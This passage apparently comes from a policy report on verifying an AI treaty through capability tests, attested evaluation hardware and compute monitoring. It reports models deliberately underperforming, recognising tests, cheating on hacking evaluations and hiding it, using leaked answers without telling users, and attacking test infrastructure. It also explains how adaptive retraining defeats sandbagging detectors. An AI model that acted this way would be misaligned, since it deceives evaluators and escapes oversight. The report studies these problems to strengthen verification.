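Taylor and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The two games together involved only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate an error rate. Both underperformers in the main game came from a single base model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Their underperformance was artificial, and it may be easier to train away than sandbagging that grew out of a model's own goals. But a model that had to work out for itself when to hold back might reveal this in its reasoning and so be easier to catch. All the tests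 had clear right answers, so the results may not apply to open-ended work such as planning research.

### Detection since the game

Later studies have mostly confirmed that detection is hard against an opponent who adapts. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a statistical check that looked only at a model's answers to school mathematics problems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 against the first underperforming model. Acting as the attacker, the researchers then retrained the model twice in response to what the check had detected. The check's score fell to 0.56, although the model was still hiding most of its ability. Each round of retraining took minutes. The models were small, with about 3 billion parameters in most runs, but the lesson for a treaty doesn't depend on their size. If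 both states know how a detector works, its success on earlier models is weak evidence that it will work on new ones.

Detectors that use a model's internals had a different fault. Soopal and colleagues trained a probe that perfectly separated an underperforming model from its unmodified original, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from models that had received harmless extra training. The probe had learned to recognise retraining rather than sandbagging, so a probe of this kind would flag GPT-4b micro whether or not it was sandbagging. Probes trained against better-matched honest models passed the researchers' accuracy standard in at most two of five trials. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites other work in which probe results varied between models and probes generalised poorly from one kind of deception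 to another.

Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a model's parameters. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it can raise an underperforming model's score by disrupting whatever causes the underperformance. For the models in the auditing game, the best score with noise averaged 9% above the original on tests where a model was underperforming and 4% above it on tests where the model was not. The difference was real but too small and inconsistent to show that a particular model was underperforming. Jang and colleagues had more success with noise on their own test models, which hid their ability less carefully.

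Asking a model whether it deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to language models that nobody had trained to underperform. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three of them, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six.

Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who feign memory loss for an insurance claim. They use multiple-choice tests, because someone who truly doesn't know the answers will score close to chance. A much lower score means that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. On 100 questions with four options each, fewer than one guesser in a thousand would score 10 or less. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this sign in small language models told to underperform and did not find it. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation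 Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studied this preference as another possible sign of sandbagging, but warns that a more sophisticated model could avoid it. A score far below chance would therefore be strong evidence of sandbagging, but a score at chance is no evidence that the model tried its best.

Visible reasoning is more useful when a model has to decide during a test to fail. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), nearly all the models' deliberate wrong answers came with written reasoning that revealed the decision, and replacing that reasoning restored the right answer. This would help most against a model that underperforms without its owner's knowledge. A model whose owner has trained it to underperform may not need to reason about doing so, and Cedar left no suspicious text. The method may also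 be becoming less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can underperform selectively only if something distinguishes a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's).

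That study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence on whether they do so unprompted. Researchers found internal signs of test recognition in a Claude model on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified's software repair tasks, compared with under 1% of real conversations. When testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found cases where the model's internal activity suggested that it took a conversation to be a graded exercise, though its answers never mentioned this.

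A model that recognises a test does not necessarily exploit it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling the response were separate abilities, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that strengthened or weakened models' awareness of tests, which changed behaviour by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. Most of this research concerns how safely models behave rather than how well they perform, so it is only indirect evidence about capability scores. Still, the uncertainty has already led one outside evaluator to decline to judge a model's alignment, because the model appeared to recognise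 the evaluation.

Developers try to solve this by making tests more realistic, but a treaty inspector would struggle to do so. The most important tests are those outside the system's declared field, and these are the easiest for it to recognise. Scientists who use a protein model never ask it about contract law, so legal questions would stand out however naturally they were worded. Inspectors could make tests inside the field realistic by borrowing records of the system's actual use, but the owner would probably refuse to show a rival what its laboratories are working on. Realism helps even less if the owner is behind the underperformance, because the owner knows when the inspectors are coming.

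### Cheating that raises scores

Scores can also be too high because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers hacking tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters within set rules. Every model AISI checked broke the rules at least sometimes. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked machines other than the target or probed the test software for the answer. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

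A setup mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model attempting it wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI says it caused no damage but could have succeeded against weaker security.

Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they had not mentioned it in their written reasoning either. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, which takes time, and believes that no undetected cheating has affected its results. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

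NIST, the American standards agency, divides cheating on tests into finding a leaked solution and gaming the automatic grader. Its examples include models that looked up walkthroughs for hacking challenges and a model that crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests of coding tasks with a leaked answer in the files, Mythos 5.1 used the answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Cheating may be becoming less common. On 6 December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported a finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat.

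Under a treaty that sets ceilings on test scores, cheating would mainly cause false alarms and disputes. Suppose a medical assistant attempts 100 hacking tasks under a 20% ceiling. It solves 12 properly and gets 15 more answers by finding them online. If every answer counts, it scores 27% and exceeds the ceiling. The score drops to 12% if the 15 count as failures, although the system might have solved some of them properly without the shortcut. The owner will argue for the lower score and the rival for the higher one. A fairer rule would be to block access to the online answers and run those 15 tasks again. The treaty would have to say who decides what counts as cheating, because any owner whose system exceeded the ceiling could claim that it had cheated.

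Some forms of cheating are themselves evidence of capability. A model that breaks into the test software has shown that it can hack, even if it did not attack the assigned target, while a model that looks up an answer has shown only that it can use a search engine.

### What a pass proves

The value of a test result depends on how often violators pass, how often honest systems pass and how common violations are. Suppose owners declare 100 systems narrow, but 20 are actually general, and 60% of those violators and 90% of the honest systems pass the test. These rates are invented because the auditing game was too small to provide real ones.

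| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest systems | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Of the 84 systems that pass, 12 are violators, so a pass lowers the chance of a violation from 20% to about 14%. Of the 16 that fail, 8 are violators, so a failure raises the chance to 50%. A government that closed every laboratory with a failed system would be wrong half the time, and it would still miss 12 of the 20 violators.

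Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same pass, and the more suspicious one would still have substantial doubts. A government that initially suspected half of all declared systems of violations would still put the chance of a violation at 40% after a pass. One that initially suspected only 5% would put it at about 3%.

Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. If a violator's second result were independent of its first, passing twice would reduce the chance of a violation to 10%. But a model that holds back on one set of hacking questions will probably hold back on the next, so a second pass adds almost no evidence of compliance.

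Training the systems before testing them would change the figures much more. The next table again assumes that 20% of declared systems are violators, and in its last two rows, training exposes most of the violators.

| Test | Violators that pass | Honest systems that pass | Chance of violation after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 60% | 90% | 14% | 50% |
| Scores after training | 10% | 90% | 3% | 69% |
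| Scores after training that also lifts some honest systems over the limit | 10% | 75% | 3% | 47% |

A pass becomes much more convincing in both of the last two rows. The honest systems' gains make a failure less convincing, though, because in the last row more than half of the systems that fail are honest.

### Training as a condition of permission

Taylor and colleagues recommend removing underperformance rather than trying to detect it, and the case for this is even stronger in a treaty. To accuse a state of sandbagging, inspectors would have to show that a person or the model intended the low score. The accused government would deny it, and no current detector could prove whether the low score was deliberate. If the treaty instead applied its limits to the score after a fixed amount of training, inspectors could refuse permission without accusing anyone.

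This rule would also change what counts as an error. In the auditing game, a gain by an honest model was a distraction. But if training on one correct example raises a supposedly narrow model's hacking score from 15% to 25%, its owner could do the same in an afternoon after the inspectors left. A rival has good reason to worry about that ability, whether or not anyone was hiding it. The treaty would have to fix the amount of training in advance, because a language model could learn almost any subject with enough training. Inspectors would also have to test on questions unlike the training example, or they would be measuring memory, as with noughts and crosses.

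AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers do not always have access to training. A treaty would need to give a rival's inspectors the right to modify a copy of the model, and to ensure that the copy was deleted afterward, because the changes might make it more dangerous than the original. The inspectors would also need assurance that it was a copy of the model in actual use.

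Inspectors would also need correct examples for every area in which a model might hide ability. Because a model like Oak can hold back in one narrow skill, a single example for each of the twelve undeclared domains may not be enough. Ten distinct kinds of task per domain would require 120 examples and 120 rounds of training and testing. Soopal and colleagues found a similar limit in their small models, where correct answers given under ordinary conditions did not restore the ability that the model hid under test conditions. In hazardous subjects, the examples themselves would be a risk. A worked solution to a hard hacking task would show the other side how the inspectors' own experts break into networks, and no government should want a worked solution to a hard virology task to circulate at all.

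Open-ended tasks, such as planning a research programme, may have no agreed correct examples to train the model on. Inspectors could instead reward the model for good results without showing it how to reach them. Jang and colleagues found that this kind of training can fail to recover an ability that a model is withholding, while training on correct examples recovered it. Their models, like those in the auditing game, were built for the experiment.

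Only language models that their owners declare to be narrow need this training. RFdiffusion, for example, has no law score to lower and could not learn from a worked example without being rebuilt. If the owner of a declared-narrow language model refused to allow the training, inspectors would have only the test scores, and in the example above a pass on scores alone changed the chance of a violation by only six percentage points.

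## Proving which model was tested without exposing secrets

A thorough test is worthless if the owner submits the wrong model. A state laboratory could submit a protein model that has lost its general abilities and keep a capable assistant for its own work. The owner will not give a rival a copy of the model it uses, because anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it. Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that an owner who saw the questions could train the model to pass.

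### From declaration to deployment

The owner first commits to one model by hashing its weights and the code that runs them, and giving the inspectors only the hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one number among billions gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to build a second file with the same hash.

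*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of the remaining steps. It uses a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that runs only approved code and can prove what it ran. In a treaty version, both sides would agree on the test program beforehand. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key held in the chip. This is called remote attestation. The model's owner and the inspectors each check the signature. The owner then sends the weights and the inspectors send the questions, both encrypted so that only this environment can read them.

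The program runs the model on the questions and releases one overall result. The hardware signs a statement containing that result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, so nobody can later attach the score to a different model. The statement goes into a public log. When the owner deploys the model, it again runs in a protected environment, which hashes the weights as they load and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log.

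| Step | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The owner declares a hash | The owner has settled on one exact file | Nobody can make two files with the same hash |
| The hardware attests to the test program | The approved program is running | The chip's key is still secret and its maker is honest |
| The hardware signs the result | This file got this score on these questions | As above, and the program has no exploitable flaw |
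| The hardware checks the model in use | This machine runs the file that passed | As above, and the inspectors know every machine that matters |

The prototype ran a small Llama model from Meta on Amazon's protected processors, without graphics chips, and produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. At that speed, generating the 50 million tokens of a long hacking test would take about ten months.

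The team also compressed the model to save memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the graphics chip. The gap is due partly to the compression. The protocol lets an owner deploy the full version based on the compressed version's result, with a signed record that the compressed version came from the full one. A treaty should not allow this, because a 7.5-point gap could put the tested version under a 20% ceiling and the deployed version over it.

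### Other ways to identify the model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), includes protected hardware among several options. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of using it to check that the trained, tested and deployed models match as medium, and expected this to take one to four years of development from November 2024. The other options depend less on chips and more on access.

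| Option | How it links the tested model to the one in use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Chips sign hashes that inspectors compare | The chips may not withstand a state's attacks |
| Audit trail | A secure record shows every change to the model | All the hardware and software beneath it must be trustworthy |
| Partial re-running | Inspectors repeat some of the owner's tests and compare results | It needs computers that both sides trust |
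| Mutually trusted data centre | Both sides guard the place where the tests run | Someone must still prove that the right model arrived |
| Inspectors on site | They watch the tests alongside the developers | They may learn secrets, or see code that isn't the real code |

A model's hash changes whether developers fix a trivial bug or train a protein model to hack, so a mismatch shows only that something changed. An audit trail could let inspectors see whether the new model is a slightly altered version of the tested one, and the treaty's rules on retesting could then take effect.

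Developers have begun to try protected testing. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot that used a biology dataset held by AISI and an open-source model that Anthropic supplied as a stand-in for its own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced tests of one of its proprietary models, a Gemini Flash Lite, on confidential benchmarks, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the questions came from unpublished sets. These trials show that the procedure works between willing partners, but they did not test whether a government could cheat.

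### Fast enough, but not yet secure enough

When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's protected mode worked on only one graphics chip at a time, too few for a large model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran it across eight newer chips in one machine. With the right settings, models ran about 1–3% slower under protection, although with standard software the loss could be 30–40%. Training slowed by 10–13%, which is tolerable for inspectors who want to train a model before testing it. The two researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

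*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that people with physical access to fully updated machines could forge attestations. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside what their products are meant to stop. A company that rents a protected machine can choose a provider it trusts, but a treaty could not rely on such trust, because the machine's owner is the party under suspicion. A state could also compromise chips before installation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes tampering in the supply chain as the more serious threat from states, because it could affect a whole production run.

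Better inspection of chips may not solve this soon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single check gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Manufacturers also usually can't repair hardware flaws after production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion. Harack judges that present hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets.

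Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. An American and a Chinese chip could each sign the result, and each government could rely on the signature from its own chip. Forging a result that both chips signed would require compromising both, but compromising either one could expose the model or the test questions. If each chip had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 1%, and the chance that at least one was would be 19%.

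A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace trust in the chip. It convinces a checker that a claim about hidden data is true without revealing anything beyond the claim. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls such proofs prohibitive for AI models and treats attestation as the less demanding alternative. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes known limits on quickly checking computations that rely on an outside source of answers, such as a laboratory assay. A test that judged protein designs by making the proteins would rely on such a source.

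For now, a guarded building looks safer than a protected chip alone. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, each side physically guards what it most fears losing. The inspectors supply, secure and operate the computers, while the owner controls the outer room, blocks wires and radio signals, and checks what people carry out. Inspectors would still need to make unannounced visits to the machines where the owner uses the model and hash what is running there.

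### A genuine score from a weak test

Scher and Thiergart distinguish between the authenticity of a test and its effectiveness. They consider authenticity nearly solved in theory for basic tests, apart from doubts about the hardware. Effectiveness depends on the science of evaluation, which is still at an early stage. One model scored 5% on a hacking test with 2 million tokens per task and 30% with 50 million, and a signature on either score would be equally valid. They also list proof that testers have drawn out a model's full capability among the things a treaty would ideally include, but warn that it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

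Thorough elicitation also conflicts with protected testing, which keeps secrets safe by having both sides fix the program in advance. A good tester changes approach after each failure, such as by writing a new scaffold, training the model on an example or examining its internal activity. The owner would have to approve new code for each change. Reading all of it would show the owner what the inspectors suspected, but code the owner could not fully read might be designed to extract the weights.

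Training changes a model's weights and therefore its hash, but the environment could sign a record that the trained copy came from the declared model by an approved method. Schnabl and colleagues built such a record for compression and suggest extending it to fine-tuning. Preserving secrecy is harder, because a tester who reads transcripts and chooses the next experiment learns far more about a model than one who receives only a score.

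*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) reports that many developers are already reluctant to give evaluators deep access to their models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could work inside a mutually trusted data centre, or that the parties could jointly build an AI system to run the experiments and report only the result. The parties would then have to show that this system was competent and that neither side had tampered with it, which is another evaluation problem. Until they can, they have to choose between a narrow test and a thorough one that exposes much more.

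### Transparency and security

States have obstructed inspections even when they had nothing to hide. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq did so after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, and the paper argues that this contributed to the 2003 war.

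In their theory, an arms-control deal must meet two requirements. Monitoring has to make cheating likely enough to be found, and it must not give the monitoring side so large a military advantage that it breaks the deal to use it. They express the first requirement as an inequality. Suppose that secret arming succeeds with probability λ in a given period, and that the other side detects a failed attempt with probability τ. Arming costs *k*, and success would leave the cheat better off by *G* than being caught and punished. A deal saves the two sides *S* in total, the value that an arms race or war would have destroyed. If the period is short enough to ignore discounting, a deal without inspections can hold only if

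[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the most the other party can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of λ = 0.1, *S* = 5, *G* = 20 and *k* = 0.5, the chance of detection τ must be at least 22%. If satellites and spies provide only 10%, the parties need inspections to make up the difference. But inspections may also reveal where to strike or which forces are weak. If they reveal too much before detection becomes likely enough, no deal is possible.

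Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces in general because they might expose weaknesses, but governments could count each other's capital ships through espionage, and they managed to limit those ships. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered arms that each side could monitor by itself. Satellites cannot observe a model's score on a law test, so a treaty based on evaluation profiles would need cooperation from the start. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, concludes from the arms-control record that capability-based AI rules are most feasible with less intrusive verification, which poorly suits tests that need access to a model's weights.

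Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never wrongly flags an honest state. Capability tests make both errors, so an AI deal would have to be valuable enough to survive false accusations as well.

Daley proposes a design rule called filterability. Evidence of compliance should be technically and institutionally separable from everything else an inspection could reveal, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley developed the rule for monitoring large training runs, but it applies equally to test results. Without it, a state that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes suspicious and demands more access, and each demand increases the fear. Daley considers it unproven that any system could meet this standard against a state.

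### What a profile would tell a rival

Suppose a government submits a large medical model, and the inspectors receive its score in all thirteen domains. High scores in virology or hacking would show a rival what the model could contribute in a conflict, and low scores would show where the state still depended on people or other systems. A hacking score of 18% under a 20% ceiling would comply with the treaty but suggest that a better scaffold could raise the model's score above the ceiling. Profiles from successive versions would reveal how fast the laboratory was improving. Daley warns that a rival could combine such outputs with hiring records or power use, and could reanalyse stored results years later with better AI.

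Testing would reveal the least about truly narrow models. A rival would learn nothing from RFdiffusion's zeros outside protein design that its owner hadn't already declared. If the treaty sets ceilings only outside the declared field, inspectors don't need the model's score within that field, which is the owner's most valuable secret. They would need it if the treaty also set ceilings on dangerous capabilities and the declared field were one of them. Testing would reveal the most about borderline models, which are also the ones that most need it.

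The inspectors could receive a single pass or fail instead. Baker and colleagues favour outputs this small because a test designed to steal secrets could extract little through them. Thirteen whole-number scores from 0 to 100 contain at most 87 bits of information, and a pass or fail contains one. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits, so neither output could transmit the weights. The advantage of a pass or fail over a profile is therefore that it reveals less about military strengths.

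That advantage disappears if the rival can repeat the test with different ceilings. It could find a score between 0 and 100 with seven pass-or-fail results by halving the range each time. The treaty would have to fix the ceilings and the number of tests in advance.

A bare pass-or-fail verdict also hides information that inspectors need to trust it. They could not see whether the score was still rising at the largest token budget, or whether a model had cheated or deliberately underperformed. The protected program could apply a stopping rule and search the transcripts itself, but AISI still relies on people to search transcripts. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because a model one point over the ceiling would produce the same output as a fully general assistant.

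A pass or fail result would therefore be enough for a clearly narrow model but not for a disputed one. For a disputed model, the treaty could allow information to be released in stages. If the model passed, nothing more would be revealed. If it failed, it would take a longer test on new questions, and only a second failure would reveal the domain and an approximate score. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes a safeguard for commercial services that keeps data inside the protected hardware unless the system records exactly what it releases, to whom and why. An inspected state could use such records to check every release, but they would not limit what its rival could infer.

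### Models that nobody submits

A profile describes only the file that inspectors tested, so every declared model could pass while a general system ran in another building. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheat will choose whichever violation the other side is least likely to detect, so better tests of declared models would make undeclared ones more attractive. To find undeclared models, inspectors would have to look for the hardware, the unexplained computation and the people involved.

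The search would begin with an inventory of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

Smaller data centres are harder to find. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one study of satellite images, an automated classifier found every data centre above that power and missed all four below it. About 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner hides the site.

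Clusters of that size are more than large enough to break a strict treaty. At the speed implied by MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100s would reach its prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 27 hours, while the 100 in the container would need 16 weeks. The chip search could therefore enforce a limit on the largest runs, but it would be much less reliable at the level MIRI proposes.

Known data centres can also run undeclared work. Compute accounting checks for this by comparing the chip-hours that the owner has declared and inspectors have verified with the total the chips could have supplied. If the difference is small, the chips could not also have done a large secret run. Scher and Thiergart rated the method's feasibility as medium and judged it to be less than a year from ready.

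Compute accounting has a small margin for error. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 269,000 of them, or 3.7%. Honest records may contain larger gaps, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP that actually used 1.5 times as much. Accounting cannot detect small changes, such as the 20 chip-hours that restored a missing ability to a protein model.

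Sensors could make the accounts harder to falsify. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running random parts of the declared tasks and measuring power use, which would show if chips were working harder than those tasks required. Cankaya and colleagues would instead place taps on every cable that enters or leaves a data centre and store hashes of the traffic. Inspectors could later ask for the original data behind a random sample of hashes and have it checked in a protected facility. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. The taps would make it hard to get a model produced by a secret run out of the building, but they would not prevent the run itself.

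*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a treaty that permits narrow training runs needs monitoring that can confirm that only approved work is running. If states don't trust the monitoring, the last resort is to switch off the chips and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off, which would also end the permitted work. Chips are therefore harder to police under a treaty that exempts narrow systems than under a complete shutdown.

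Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need no new technology and could expose a secret model of any size, but Baker and colleagues caution that their success depends on how many people know about the model and how loyal those people are. Intelligence agencies can also look for the effects of an undeclared model. Scher and Thiergart expect widespread economic or military use to be fairly visible, but consider AI development and cyber operations much harder to detect. The profiles of declared models could help with this search. If a state's hackers did something that none of its declared models could do, its rivals would have grounds to demand an inspection, although skilled hackers might have done it without an undeclared model.

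## Who would run the tests and judge the results

Whoever runs a test chooses the scaffold, sets the token budget and reads the transcripts, and any of these can change whether the score exceeds a treaty's limit. Suppose China trains a very large medical model under a carveout, and the treaty caps its hacking score at 20%. The model's developer, a Chinese government institute, an American institute, an international body or a private firm could run the test. The table gives rough judgements of each.

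| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Acceptable to both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Highest for its own model | None | No |
| Its own government's institute | Good, if the government insists | Varies by country | Independent of the company but not of the state | Only to the owner |
| The rival's institute | Only what the treaty grants | High in the United States | Has a reason to find violations | If the inspections are reciprocal |
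| A joint or international body | Only what the treaty grants | Would have to be built up | The best of the five | Most likely |
| A private assessor | Whatever its client allows | High in a few specialities | Depends on who pays | Doubtful |

A developer knows its own model best, but it would gain so much from a low score that a rival would not accept its verdict. Inspectors should still have the right to demand the developer's best scaffold and training records, because otherwise they would have to work out from scratch how to get the most from the model.

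Government institutes already test unreleased models, but only with the companies' consent. UK AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024 jointly with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI early access to their models since 2024, and many other leading laboratories followed in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in February 2025 as a network of existing universities and research institutes rather than a single government laboratory. These bodies can check companies for their own governments, but they can't reassure a rival state, which may suspect the government itself of violating the treaty.

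National institutes also test rival countries' models when they can get them. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST published the results. AISI has evaluated two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The developers had published the weights of all three, so the institutes didn't need permission. They had less freedom with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they tested in July 2026, before its weights were due to be released. According to NIST, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. A secret medical model would be even harder to get access to. China might also object to testing by CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on advanced chips.

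Skilled testers can also lose control of a test. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". If an American institute had such an accident with a Chinese model, the two governments would probably disagree about who was responsible, so a treaty should settle responsibility in advance.

### Whether different institutes get the same result

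The best evidence comes from a late-2024 trial described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The American, British and Singaporean institutes, whose experts met weekly, each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on school mathematics problems and on reading questions, some of which had no answer.

| Institute | Mathematics (share correct) | Reading (F1 score, which combines precision and recall) |
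|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |

The mathematics scores differed by more than 5 points until the institutes exchanged code and output logs and went through the transcripts together. They traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different software for reading the answers. After they corrected for this, all three scores were within 2 points of each other.

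The reading scores differed by almost 10 points for another reason. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The institutes varied the prompting on purpose to see how much it would matter, and debugging would not have closed the gap. A treaty could handle such differences by using the highest score that any tester obtained within the rules. It would then have to allow for luck, because false alarms accumulate across testers as they do across domains. Three independent testers, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would wrongly flag a permitted model 14% of the time.

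Scores can also depend on the language of the test. The American institute tested the same model in fourteen languages, and it did best in English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) describes the network's second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test and compared AI graders with human ones. If an American team tested a model in English and a Chinese team tested it in Chinese, they might get different scores even if both were honest and made no mistakes, so the treaty would need to require testing in both languages.

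Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on a third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants studied how test conditions affected two unnamed models and did not set out to compare institutes. On one set of hacking tasks, a new prompt cut one model's score from 67.5% to 62%, and another prompt cut the other's from 56.5% to 50.8%. On about half the tasks in that set, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

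Some failures may have had little to do with the models. An automated scan of the transcripts found that in about half the runs, the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. The scan also flagged failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in few of the easy ones. A state that hosted its own model's test could introduce such faults deliberately and blame them on bad luck. The inspectors should therefore build the test environment themselves and run a model of known ability in it first.

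The exercise also shows how quickly a test procedure can go out of date. Both models gained almost nothing from budgets above 1 million tokens, so a protocol written then could reasonably have set that as its limit. That limit would be far too low for newer models.

The institutes' scores agreed closely on an easy test after they shared their code, but not when they used different prompts. The governments involved were also friendly with each other, and no Chinese institute took part in any of the three exercises. The American institute is missing from the third exercise's list of participants. The later test of Kimi K3 doesn't provide another comparison, because the British and American institutes published one merged result instead of two separate ones.

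### Access inside the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave security officials 60 days to devise a way to decide which frontier models are "covered" and to set up voluntary government access to those models for 30 days before release, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one without existing statutory authority or a new law. A month earlier, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had proposed voluntary testing through CAISI for the same reason.

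Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The benchmarks for choosing covered models are secret, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts some secrecy about technical details but calls for the government to publish the standard of evidence. In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed another unknown that matters for a treaty: whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the order gives the American government its preview before any other trusted partner.

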